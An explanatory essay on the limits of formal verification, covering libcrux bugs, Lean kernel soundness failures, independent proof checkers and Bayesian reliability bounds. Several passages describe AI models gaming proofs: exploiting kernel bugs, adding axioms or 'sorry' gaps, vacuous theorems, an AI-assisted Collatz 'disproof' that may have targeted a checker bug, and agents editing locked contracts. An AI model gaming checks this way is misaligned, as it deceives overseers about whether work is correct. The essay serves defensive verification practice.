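A doubled constant caused one of the nine. ML-DSA is a US standard for digital signatures designed to resist quantum computers. A program checking a signature must reject it if certain numbers in it reach a limit, which is 130,994 in the smallest version of the standard. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen’s libcrux* (2026), a post from Kobeissi's company, shows that libcrux used 262,066 instead. The signature format cannot hold a number above 131,072, so the check could never reject anything.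 A malicious signer could have produced signatures that libcrux accepted and other programs rejected.

The build files listed 27 ML-DSA modules as verified, mostly arithmetic, encoding and type definitions. They put the top-level code for signing, checking signatures and generating keys on a separate list of modules whose proofs the build accepts without checking.

Unverified code can also misuse a verified function. libcrux's verified decryption function returns an error if someone has tampered with a message. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) describes an unverified wrapper around this function that crashed on any error, so a single malformed message could stop the program. The file contained the correct error handling, but it was commented out.

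The running code was right in the four cases where the flaw was in a specification or proof. One case concerns ML-KEM, a related standard for agreeing on secret keys, which stores some numbers in compressed form. Zero should decompress to zero, but the formal specification had the wrong rounding constant, so a one-bit 0 became 832. Another specification left out a step of the encryption, a third defined multiplication wrongly, and the fourth flaw was a false lemma that 12-bit numbers fit in one bit. A proof that the correct program met the first of these specifications would have failed and exposed the error, but the build never checked that proof.

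In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) replied for Cryspen in February, before Symbolic Software published the flaws in specifications and proofs. He wrote that formal verification does not make a library free of bugs, and that the company tells its users what it has verified and what they must trust. libcrux was still a pre-release library, much of it unverified, and its repository recorded the status of each module. The company tested the unverified code with standard test data, but only on common platforms. Bhargavan took the blame for one bug, in fallback code for processors that lack a certain instruction, and announced clearer documentation.

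He describes an older library, HACL*, whose 245,000 lines of verified source generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly. The library also includes 1,800 lines of unverified C, equal to just over 1% of the generated code. In nine years, the team twice had to correct a specification, but users more often found bugs in the unverified C.

Bhargavan also wrote that nobody had found a bug in libcrux's verified code. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* disputes this, citing the errors in the specifications and the false lemma. The disagreement is partly about what counts as verified code. None of the thirteen reports describes verified code that computes a wrong result, and *cross checking post quantum kem part 2* reports about 10 million runs in which libcrux's ML-KEM agreed with other implementations. However, the documentation marked at least one module as fully verified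 when the standard build skipped its proofs, which would have misled anyone relying on it.

In March, Cryspen fixed the two ML-DSA errors in unverified code and credited the finder. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but reports that the two projects differed significantly in how well they documented the boundary between verified and unverified code and in whether their automated builds ran the proofs.

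### Which machine the proof assumes

Binary search is the best-known case of a correct proof that rests on a false assumption about the machine. In *Programming Pearls* (1986), Jon Bentley proved a binary search program correct by hand and then tested it. Twenty years later, Joshua Bloch, who had written the version in Java's standard library, reported that the sum of `lo` and `hi` could overflow in both programs. Bentley's proof did not rule this out because it treated integers as unlimited.

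Suppose an array has 1.5 billion elements and the key is near the end. The program first checks position 750,000,000, finds a smaller value, and sets `lo` to 750,000,001. The next sum is 2,250,000,001, which exceeds the largest signed 32-bit integer, 2,147,483,647. It wraps round to −2,044,967,295, so `mid` becomes −1,022,483,647. A Java program then stops with an error, while a C program may read whatever is stored at that offset.

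No array of up to 2^30 elements, about 1.07 billion, can trigger the bug. Few computers in 1986 could hold a larger one, so Bentley's tests had little chance of finding it. Dafny can find it without any large array if the programmer replaces the unlimited integers with a type like this:

```
newtype int32 = x: int | -0x8000_0000 <= x < 0x8000_0000
```

Dafny then rejects `lo + hi`, as Verus would. The programmer can either compute the middle differently or add a precondition that limits the array to 2^30 elements. The precondition leaves the code unchanged, but the signer has to tell callers about the limit.

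The same program can also treat overflow differently from one build to the next. By default, Rust stops a program on integer overflow in debug builds, which developers use for testing, but lets the number wrap round to zero in release builds, which customers use. The hpke-rs library counted encrypted messages with a 32-bit number. In a release build, the counter would have returned to zero after about 4.3 billion messages under one key and reused old message numbers, the same kind of repetition that the attack on WPA2 exploited. The library checked for a maximum count, but the maximum was larger than any 32-bit number. A proof that assumes unlimited integers would miss this bug, and a test in a debug build would crash instead of reusing message numbers.

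Hardware can depart from its model too. Coopersmith (2026), in *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs*, reminded a security mailing list that formal proofs gave no protection against Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks that became public in 2018. To save time, processors guess which instructions will be needed, run them early, and discard the results if the guess was wrong. The discarded work still affects which data sit in the processor's fast memory, and an attacker can detect this by timing later reads. Most processor models used in proofs leave out the guessing and the timing. A proof that a program keeps a key secret may therefore not hold on a real processor, though a proof that binary search returns the right position is unaffected.

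### Which axioms the proof uses

An axiom is a statement that the proof checker accepts without proof. In Lean, the command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, lists every axiom that the theorem depends on, including those used by other theorems in its proof. Ordinary proofs depend on at most three:

- `propext`: two statements that imply each other are equal.
- `Classical.choice`: a proof that a type has an element can be used to pick one.
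- `Quot.sound`: equivalent objects become equal when Lean groups them into classes.

An unfinished proof adds `sorryAx` to the list. Rocq has a similar command, `Print Assumptions`, and Dafny has `dafny audit`.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows why a signer should run the command even when Lean's editor displays its usual marks of approval. The security company found a fault in a function that extracts part of a text. When the function was used to extract one byte at a position far beyond the end of the text, Lean's logical definition gave an empty text, but the compiled function returned the whole text.

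Lean can run compiled code during a proof and accept the result as true, which is faster than working through the logical definition. Trail of Bits used the definition to prove that a piece of extracted text was empty, and the compiled code to prove that it wasn't. Since anything follows from a contradiction, they could then prove Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The kernel worked correctly, but the proof relied on an axiom that amounts to trusting the compiler. `#print axioms` listed this axiom alongside the three standard ones. Lean's developers removed the mismatch within five days of the report.

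Some standard Lean tools use compiled code in this way, so the extra axiom doesn't prove that anyone cheated. But it makes the compiler part of the trusted base, and other proof checkers cannot recheck the result because they have no access to the compiler.

Assumptions are harder to spot when they look like ordinary definitions. The faulty multiplication in libcrux's specification multiplied its first argument by itself and ignored the second, so 2 times 0 was 4. The same file stated rules for correct multiplication, such as that a product with zero is zero, but didn't prove them, so the verifier F* accepted them as axioms. The developers had also hidden the definition from F*'s solver, so it never derived the contradiction. An auditor of such a project has to search the specification files for unproved statements as well as read the theorem.

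### Whether it compiles from source

A file that shows no errors on its author's computer may fail elsewhere, because Lean and its mathematics library change often. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* therefore asks for a complete project that records the exact versions. It also asks whether the build includes the file with the main theorem. If no other file imports that file, the build can succeed without checking the proof.

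libcrux's false lemma survived in a similar way. The build skipped the proofs of slow modules unless the user changed a setting, and Symbolic Software found no automated build that changed it. Bhargavan had written that every change must pass verification before the company accepts it. Both can be true, since a project may run its verifier on every change and still have told the verifier to accept some modules unchecked. A signer should look for such settings before treating a clean build as evidence.

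This step takes a lot of computing power for very large proofs. Anthropic asked the mathematician behind Xena to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is 13 million lines of Lean and unrelated to the Trail of Bits trick. His machine ran out of memory. He declined to make any claim about the proof until Anthropic gave him access to a computer with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, where it compiled.

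Compiling a stranger's proof is also risky, because Lean runs the project's code during the build. That code could delete files or change how Lean interprets the theorem. A project might redefine the natural numbers so that a statement looks like a famous theorem but means something else. Lean's developers provide a tool called comparator for such cases. The signer writes the theorem statement in a separate file that the model cannot edit. The tool builds the submitted project in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of the computer, and exports the proof. Outside the sandbox, it checks the exported proof with Lean's kernel and compares the theorem with the signer's version. According to Reservoir, Lean's package index, the signer can also list the permitted axioms and add a second proof checker.

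### Whether a second proof checker accepts it

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture states that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Nobody has found a counterexample. Kumar's proof had no gaps marked `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust, accepted it.

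The proof was invalid. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (De Moura, 2026) explains that the kernel failed to check part of the definition of certain complicated data types, so it could accept any false theorem. Lean's normal front end would have caught the faulty definition, so someone could exploit the bug only by passing the definition directly to the kernel. The developers had a fix ready one hour after receiving a report with a minimal example.

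nanoda did check the part that the kernel skipped, but the copy that accepted the proof was a week old and had an unrelated bug. The proof was built so that the expression the kernel ignored was one that this bug let through. nanoda's developers had already fixed the bug, so a current copy would have rejected the proof. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but could not rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda.

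Another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had ported that part of the code. As with programs that vote on an answer, a second checker adds less protection if it shares code with the first.

Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of the proof assistant Isabelle, drew a harsher conclusion in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026). Lean stores a complete record of each proof so that other checkers can examine it. Paulson considers these records a burden with little benefit, and wrote that he knew of no case of an independent checker catching an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He also objects to the size of kernels like Lean's. Isabelle and related systems use code outside the kernel to derive complicated data types from a few basic principles, so a mistake in that code cannot make the kernel accept a false theorem.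 Paulson acknowledges that Isabelle has had such bugs too, but says it has had far fewer than some other systems.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had also used an AI system specialised in security to search Lean's kernel for further mistakes. Two days later, de Moura reported that it had found several and that nanoda had caught all of them. Although these mistakes came from a deliberate search rather than from proofs submitted in good faith, they show that a second checker can reject what the first accepts. Paulson's objection to large kernels is harder to answer, because the July bug was in the sort of feature that he would keep outside the kernel. Lean's developers have since started to simplify Lean's kernel.

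They also began to prove checkers correct. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes two that Lean included from October. Claude wrote the first, con-leche, and its proof under close supervision from Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean. The proof establishes that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. No model can make a false statement such as 0 = 1 true, so con-leche can never accept a proof of such a statement. Con-leche checked Lean's entire mathematics library in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads.

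This theorem has its own trusted base. It assumes that the set theory is free of contradictions. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. The official kernel checked con-leche's proof, so a kernel bug could in principle have let a mistake through. Con-leche also runs on Lean's compiler and runtime, where the 23-byte bug had been.

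The other new checker, con-ron, addresses the last problem. Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and to prove that the translation follows the same algorithm. A fault in Lean's runtime is unlikely to have an exact counterpart in Rust's, so a runtime fault is much less likely to let an invalid proof past both checkers than past one. One command, `lake check --paranoid`, runs a proof through the official kernel, nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. The method doesn't yet work for the largest projects, some of which exceed 50 million lines.

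### How far these failures should lower confidence

Kernel bugs are the most alarming failures because they could affect any theorem, but a signer will probably meet other failures more often. A model under pressure to deliver a proof might look for a kernel bug instead of doing the work. However, Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an agent try to exploit Lean's bugs unless someone asked it to, only publicity stunts made to look that way. This is one well-placed observer's experience up to December 2026, not a measured rate, and agents may behave differently as they improve.

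Models have easier ways to cheat, such as the gaps, extra axioms and vacuous statements that Agarwal and colleagues found. Printing the axioms and comparing the theorem with a locked copy takes minutes and catches most of these problems. A second checker is still worth running because it now takes only a single command, but it cannot replace those two steps.

CompCert, libcrux and lean-zip have a good record for code inside the verification boundary. These are only three projects, and people search hardest for bugs where they expect to find them. Still, in each case the testers ran the proved code heavily and had good reason to publicise a failure.

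The failures around the boundary are a reason to trust the word "verified" less, but they only slightly weaken the case for trusting a precise theorem about named modules. They also show where a team should focus its testing. A fuzzer found lean-zip's archive bug overnight. The fallback bug that Bhargavan admitted to was discovered when libcrux produced different keys from the same seed on two ARM computers, a test any customer could have run.

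## How to choose and combine evidence for one system

A whole system usually needs both proof and measurement, because the claims about its parts are of different kinds. Whoever signs off on the system should ask for proof when the property can be stated exactly and either a single failure would do serious harm or an attacker can choose the input. Measurement is the better choice when the claim is about a rate, when the result depends on people or the physical world, or when there is no agreed specification.

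| Kind of property | Example | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rule for every input | A transfer never creates money | Proof |
| Exact rule that attackers will probe | A malformed file cannot corrupt memory | Proof, with fuzzing of the code outside the verification boundary |
| Exact rule for every order of events | A crash never leaves half a transfer | Proof about the program's own steps, with crash tests of the database |
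| Rate or percentile | 99% of requests finish within 300 milliseconds | Measurement under realistic load |
| Behaviour of people, machines or other companies | A sensor stays within its stated range | Measurement and continued monitoring |
| Judgement with no agreed definition | A payment looks fraudulent | Measurement on labelled cases, with proved limits around the judgement |

An exact specification alone doesn't justify the effort of a proof. The date format on a receipt is easy to specify, but a few tests are enough, because a mistake does little harm and an attacker gains nothing from it.

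### A payment service in five parts

Suppose a model has written a service that moves money between customers' accounts and takes card payments through an outside provider. The person signing off on the service needs separate claims for the transfers and the card payments.

| Part | Claim | Evidence | What stays unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance arithmetic | Every transfer moves exactly the stated amount | Proof with 64-bit integers, plus tests of the compiled code | Whether the contract has the right rules for fees and refunds |
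| Database writes | After any crash, a transfer has happened completely or not at all | Proof that assumes the database keeps its documented promises, plus crash tests | Faults in the database or disk that the crash tests didn't trigger |
| Outside provider | The service never asks for the same payment under two labels | Proof for every sequence of replies, including none | Whether the provider recognises a repeated label |
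| Response time | At least 99% of requests finish within 300 milliseconds | Timings from realistic traffic | Loads and network faults outside the sample |
| Fraud classifier | It stops 90% of fraud and blocks fewer than 1 in 500 genuine payments | Results on recent payments with known outcomes | New kinds of fraud, and wrong labels |

For the balance arithmetic, let *b* be the balances before a transfer of *x* cents from account *s* to account *t*, and *b′* the balances afterwards. The postcondition is

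> *b′*[*s*] = *b*[*s*] − *x*, *b′*[*t*] = *b*[*t*] + *x*, and every other balance is unchanged

The precondition is that *x* is positive, that *s* holds at least *x* cents, and that *s* and *t* are different accounts. The last condition is easy to forget. A program might read both balances, calculate both new values and then write them. If a customer with 100 cents sends 30 to the same account, this program writes 70 and then 130, so the customer gains 30 cents. Random tests that pick both accounts from a million would hit this case about once in a million transfers. A proof attempt without the condition fails because the postcondition then requires one balance to have two values. With the condition added, the signer still has to check that the calling code rejects such transfers.

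Timing creates a similar problem in the database. Two withdrawals of 80 cents from an account holding 100 cents may both read the balance before either updates it. A proof can cover every order of these steps, but only by assuming that the database keeps transactions from interfering with each other. The team can test that assumption by running many withdrawals at once and stopping the process at random moments.

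When the outside payment provider doesn't reply, the service cannot determine whether the customer has paid. The usual remedy is to give each payment a unique label and retry the request with the same label, so that the provider can recognize the repeat and avoid charging twice. The proof covers how the service assigns and reuses labels. To check how the provider handles them, the team can test against the provider's trial system and compare both companies' records every day.

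The response-time claim allows some slow requests, so the clean-record formula is unnecessarily strict. If 60 of 10,000 independently sampled requests are slow, the true share of slow requests is below about 0.75% with 95% confidence, which supports the claim. If all 10,000 requests came from a single busy minute, they would not be independent, because one overloaded database could delay them all.

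Fraud detection is harder to measure because fraud is rare. If 1 payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, a random sample of 1,000 payments contains about one case, far too few to estimate a detection rate. The two rates in the claim can also mislead, because in a million payments a classifier that just meets both targets stops 900 fraudulent ones but blocks nearly 2,000 genuine ones. Proof can't ensure that the classifier judges payments correctly, but it can establish limits on the damage, for example that no payment above €10,000 leaves without human approval, whatever score the classifier gives.

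### Cryptographic code

Cryptographic code meets every condition for proof. Its functions usually have mathematical definitions already, attackers choose the inputs, and a wrong output looks as random as a right one. Klaus and colleagues worked on software that lets one computer check that another ran a program correctly, without rerunning the program. A mistake in one step of this method can silently corrupt every such check.

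For one of these steps, the theorem is that the Rust function returns the same value as an operation on polynomials in a separate library of definitions, so the team didn't have to invent a description of the right answer. But somebody still had to choose limits on the inputs. The translation to Lean also doesn't cover Rust code marked "unsafe", in which the programmer takes over some of the compiler's memory checks. Tests still have to cover that code and differences between processors, like the one that exposed libcrux's fallback bug.

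### Cedar's proved model and tested code

Amazon divided the work differently for Cedar, a language for rules about who may do what in an application. Cedar allows a request only if at least one "permit" rule applies and no "forbid" rule does. The team wrote a small model of Cedar in Lean, proved properties of it, and then tested whether the production Rust code behaved the same way (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024, *How We Built Cedar*).

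The model has 1,673 lines and its proofs have 5,714, while the production code for the main components has 15,693. One theorem is that a "forbid" rule always overrides a "permit" rule. Another is that running a rule accepted by the validator, which checks rules before use, never causes a type error on suitable data, such as comparing a name with a number.

The team considered running the Lean program itself in production, which would have removed the gap between model and code. They decided against it because few programmers know Lean, it had few libraries, and the C code it generates is hard to debug. They also thought the tools for directly proving Rust code were too limited. Those tools have improved greatly since 2024, so a team starting now might choose differently.

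Work on the proofs exposed 4 bugs, and random testing found another 21. Ten of the 21 were disagreements between the Lean model and the Rust code. Sometimes the model was wrong, so the comparison tested the specification as well as the code. In one case, the model rejected a valid internet address. In another, the two programs measured text length in different units, and the team dropped the feature because it would have confused users.

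Testing missed an input that made the validator run forever, because the generator was extremely unlikely to produce it. Proving that every function terminates exposed the problem. Other missed bugs were in code that the tests didn't reach, such as the handling of malformed rules.

The number of test runs was also a poor measure of their value. The team ran each test daily for six hours, usually on millions of inputs, but 35.5% of the conditions from one generator were just "true" or "false" and exercised little of the code. A new generator reduced that share to 9.7%. Neither generator imitates customers' real rules, so even millions of runs without a failure would not support an estimate of the failure probability per demand.

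A payment team could copy this arrangement by writing a short Lean model of the accounts and comparing it with the code on random sequences of transfers. The comparison matters even more if a language model writes the Lean version. Tolmach and Klaus report that researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a database that keeps copies on several machines. Claude essentially reproduced the published description of the general method that Etcd uses. The result passed every check on the model itself but had little to do with Etcd's code.

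### What aviation standards credit

Commercial aircraft software normally follows DO-178C, a 2011 standard. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* gives the European regulator's guidance on it, which matches the American guidance as far as practicable. The more dangerous a failure would be, the more objectives a developer must meet, from 26 at level D to 71 at level A.

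Meeting the objectives doesn't produce a failure probability. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) points out that most of the required work is examining requirements, designs and code, whereas a failure probability describes a running program. Tests under the standard check each requirement and exercise the structure of the code, but they are not a random sample from the operational profile, so a signer can't put the number of tests into the clean-record formula.

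DO-333, the formal methods supplement, lets proof replace some of these tests. Measures such as the share of code lines that the tests ran make no sense for a proof, so the supplement has four substitutes, which Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, explain:

- The proof must cover each requirement completely, and the developer must justify every assumption behind it.
- The requirements must specify an output for every input condition.
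- The developer must show that no output depends on an input it shouldn't depend on.
- A reviewer must look for code that serves no requirement.

The developer also has to show that the proof applies to the program that runs on the aircraft. *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context* (Brown, Delseny and colleagues, 2010) described the planned supplement. If the proof concerns source code, the developer must show that compilation preserves the proved property. Someone must also check that the formal statement accurately expresses the written requirement. Even then, according to the paper, testing of the executable program would remain mandatory.

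Airbus used this division of work on parts of the software for the A380, the A350 and the A400M military transport. Engineers wrote contracts for individual C functions during design, and a tool tried to prove that the code met them. These proofs replaced tests of individual functions. Airbus still tested the assembled software, including its timing and its behaviour on the hardware, because the requirements at that level were written in ordinary language. Moy and Ledinot report that the proofs reduced the total effort, mainly by making maintenance easier. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) cites typical savings of 30% to 50% from industry surveys, but Airbus has published no figures of its own.

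A payment team could divide its work along the same line, with proofs for the balance functions and tests for the assembled service.

### Functional safety, and code written by AI

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as shutting down a chemical plant. Unlike DO-178C, it ties safety levels to numerical targets. The software part of the draft third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), sets the lowest rate of dangerous failure that anyone may claim for a single system. The limit is an average of one failure in 100,000 demands for a system that rarely has to act, and one in a billion hours for a system that acts continuously.

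An annex to the 2010 edition applies statistical reasoning from failure-free operation to software with an operating history. By the rule of three, demonstrating the 1-in-100,000 target at 95% confidence takes about 300,000 failure-free demands, which is feasible for a simple shutdown function. Demonstrating the billion-hour target this way is as infeasible here as it is for aircraft.

IEC 61508 treats proof as a technique for reducing the risk of design faults and assigns it no such number. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) notes that the standard recommends formal methods at every safety level except the lowest. The draft clarifies the requirements for formal methods and refers to IEC's 2024 technical specification on proving exact properties of software. In *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (2013), Strigini and Povyakalo object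 to the usual way of linking techniques to targets, because there is no scientific basis for inferring a particular failure probability from a list of methods.

None of these standards has requirements specifically for code that a language model wrote. DO-178C and DO-333 predate such models. The draft of IEC 61508 covers artificial intelligence only by referring to outside guidance. Voting on the general part closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's 2026 listing, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

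The existing rules for tools still apply to some extent. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) explains that DO-178C groups code generators with compilers, as tools that can introduce errors. A developer can justify trust in a compiler by examining the compiler or its output, but for a language model only examining the output is realistic. The IEC draft has an annex on confidence in software tools, which covers their documentation, versions and history of use. A model that its supplier updates without notice would be hard to assess on those criteria. In practice, the person signing off under either standard would have to verify AI-written code as thoroughly as code from an unknown programmer.

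### Adding 1,000 clean tests to a proof

The standards treat proof and test counts separately, but Bayes' theorem can combine them. Suppose the signer is 90% confident that the balance code is faultless, meaning it has no fault that could cause a failure in its intended use. The code then passes 1,000 independent tests drawn from the operational profile, and the signer wants to know the chance that it fails on the next demand.

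Strigini and Povyakalo's method needs no detailed belief about how bad the code is if it does have a fault. Let *P* be the confidence that it is faultless, and suppose that otherwise it fails with probability *q* per demand. Faultless code always passes *n* tests, while faulty code passes them with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*. After *n* clean tests, the chance of failure on the next demand is

> (1 − *P*) · *q* · (1 − *q*)^*n* / (*P* + (1 − *P*) · (1 − *q*)^*n*)

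The signer doesn't know *q*, so the conservative choice is the value that makes this result largest. If *q* were 1 in 100, the tests would almost certainly have exposed the fault. If it were 1 in 10,000, the tests would probably have missed the fault, but it would rarely cause a failure, and the result is about 0.9 in 100,000. The result is largest when *q* is about 1 in 960. Code with that failure rate has a 35% chance of passing all 1,000 tests, so passing them lowers the probability of a fault from 10% to 3.8%. Multiplying 3.8% by 1 in 960 gives about 4 in 100,000.

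Faulty code might have any of many failure rates. For any spread of possible rates, a single rate gives the same chance of passing the first *n* tests. Strigini and Povyakalo prove that replacing the spread with that single rate never raises the predicted chance of passing further tests. The worst case therefore always has just two possible failure rates, zero and one other value.

A uniform prior with no special belief in faultlessness gives 1/(*n* + 2), or about 1 in 1,000, which is 25 times higher. The whole improvement comes from the signer's 90% confidence that the code is faultless. At 50% confidence, the worst case would be about 28 in 100,000, and at 99% it would be about 0.4 in 100,000. With no confidence in faultlessness, the worst-case method gives no useful bound, however many tests the code passes.

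A uniform prior is optimistic when combined with the 90%, even though it looks pessimistic. If the remaining 10% is spread evenly over all failure rates from 0 to 1, the chance of failure on the next demand drops to about 1 in 9 million, because most of that 10% goes to failure rates so high that a few clean tests rule them out. Strigini and Povyakalo warn against this mistake and also warn that the worst case depends on the question. The signer therefore can't present the 3.8% from this calculation as a conservative estimate of the chance that the code is faulty.

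The difference from the uniform prior grows over longer periods:

| Further demands after 1,000 clean tests | Worst-case chance of any failure, with 90% confidence | Chance of any failure, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 2.6% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 7.3% | 91% |
| No limit | 10% | Approaches 100% |

Faultless code never fails, so the middle column can't exceed 10%. For a long-lived product, this ceiling is more useful than the figure for the next demand.

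The calculation also supports releasing a product in stages. The worst-case chance of failure during the next stage is 2.6% whenever that stage has as many demands as the failure-free record so far. A payment team could therefore start with a few customers and double the total number of payments with each stage. Rushby and colleagues think aircraft certification already works roughly like this. In their view, evidence from before approval covers a small fleet for a few months, and failure-free operation then supports a larger fleet.

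A single failure invalidates the argument, because it shows that the code is not faultless, and the worst-case failure probability then rises to nearly 1. Salako and Muhammad show that an assessor can regain some confidence through further operation without failures, but only if the assessor stated more detailed beliefs about low failure rates at the start.

### Where the 90% could come from

An accepted proof doesn't by itself justify 90% confidence, since the contract may be wrong, the failure may come from unproved code, or the proof may rest on a false assumption. A signer could estimate the probability of each problem, for example 6% for the contract, 3% for nearby unproved code, and 1% for the compiler, proof checker and hardware combined. The chance of at least one problem is then at most the sum, 10%, even if the problems are related.

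The numbers in such a list need evidence, and Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two sources. The first is a developer's record with similar products. By the clean-record formula, 29 faultless products in a row would support a 90% success rate at 95% confidence. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, likewise base the probability on operating experience with earlier systems. The second source is knowledge of how many faults a process leaves in the code and what share of them verification catches. If the code has an average of one fault before verification, and verification catches 90% of faults, an average of 0.1 remains, so the chance that any fault remains is at most 10%.

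Both arguments depend on knowing that some past product was faultless, which nobody can observe. Strigini and Povyakalo avoid this problem by replacing "faultless" with a failure probability very close to zero, which a long record without failures can support. Past products may also not resemble the new one. If the team switches to a new language model, the old record may no longer apply.

Rushby and colleagues proposed asking certifiers how many of 100 systems that met a given set of objectives would ever fail because of a fault in their detailed requirements. But experts may answer such questions badly because they seldom learn the true answer for any system. The evidence on AI-written contracts without human review is discouraging. In the VerusEval experiment, fewer than half of the programs that passed verification also passed every check on their contracts.

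The tests must also be able to reveal the faults that the signer is worried about. If the contract and the test oracle share a misreading of the fee rules, the proof succeeds and all 1,000 tests pass, but customers pay the wrong fee. A 1% chance of a shared misreading that affects one payment in ten adds about 1 in 1,000 to the chance of failure, which is about 25 times the calculated 4 in 100,000. Someone who has not seen the contract should therefore work out the expected fees for the tests. If the signer used the 1,000 tests to arrive at the 90%, they must not be counted again as separate evidence.

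Belief in faultlessness also helps when doubt about the tests' independence makes a very long clean record lose its value, a problem that Salako and Zhao found. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains that if the code could be faultless, the record has a favourable explanation that doesn't become less likely as the record grows.

### Proofs about the physical world

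Some researchers want to extend proof from software to its effects on the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a general plan with three components: a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that world model.

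The main objection is that people can test the world model but cannot prove that its description of traffic, weather or human behaviour is correct. If the proof rules out harm whenever the model holds, the remaining risk is at most the chance that reality departs from the model. To show that this chance is below one in a billion, the team would need as much data as it would to test the system directly.

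The payment service has the same problem on a small scale. The proof about card payments assumes that the provider treats a repeated label as the same payment. If the provider breaks this rule once in 10,000 repeats, some customers pay twice even though the theorem is true. Avionics proofs also depend on assumptions about the surroundings. Moy and Ledinot note that a common one is that a sensor's readings stay within a certain range.

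A sensor can also give a wrong reading that is well within its range. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor reported the wrong angle. A proof that the software responded correctly to its input would not have prevented the crashes. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) uses the 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear accident as examples of how badly a safety assessment made before operation can go wrong.

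Supporters can answer that a proof reduces a vague question about safety to a list of assumptions, which are often easier to check than the whole system. A world model can also allow a wide range of events, such as any delay in the provider's reply, rather than predict exactly what will happen, and the proof then holds for all of them. The service can watch for events outside that range and stop taking payments when one occurs. This works well when there are few assumptions and a breach is visible in time. A proof about human behaviour over months would need many assumptions, and breaches wouldn't be visible in time, so most of the uncertainty would remain in the world model.

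### When an agent changes the code

Strigini and Povyakalo treat a repaired program as a new product, with a new prior and no test record. Taken literally, this would leave a payment service that changes every day with almost no evidence. What the team has to repeat depends on what changed:

| Change | Proof | Tests and measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Code inside the verification boundary, same contract | Run the checker again and repair the proof if it fails | Repeat tests of the compiled program and its speed |
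| Code outside the boundary | Check that the proof's assumptions about this code still hold | Restart the count of clean tests |
| Contract | A person reviews the new contract, then the agent proves it | Work out the expected outputs again |
| Compiler, library or processor | Check the assumptions, and redo any proof about machine code | Repeat tests on the new build |
| Provider's behaviour or customers' habits | Check the assumptions about them | Take a new sample, even though the code is the same |
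| Fraud classifier | Recheck any proved limits around it that changed | Measure again on recent payments that the classifier has not seen |

Rechecking source-level proofs can be quick. Cedar's took about three minutes, including compiling the models. Its team also saved a compact set of inputs from earlier fuzzing and ran them on every change, which caught several bugs before the daily tests started. These tests are good at catching old mistakes, but passing them doesn't re-establish an estimate of the failure probability after a change.

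Frequent releases also raise the chance that at least one has a fault. If each of 50 weekly releases independently has a 90% chance of being faultless, the chance that all of them are is about 0.5%, and on average about five will have a fault. Proof helps if the contract stays the same, because rechecking the proof removes most of the new doubt about the changed code. Most of the overall doubt may concern the contract, and the team takes on that doubt only once. The team loses this advantage if an agent can edit the contract along with the code, which is another reason to keep the contract locked.

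A team might argue that a new version is at least as good as the old one, so the old one's record should count as evidence for it. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, analyse claims of this kind. The team needs a reason to believe in the improvement, such as a proof that the two versions return the same results. It also can't simply reuse its old beliefs about the failure probability as the new prior. Even if the new version is better, those beliefs can lead to overconfident predictions after testing because, like the uniform prior, they may put too much weight on failure rates that a short clean run would rule out.
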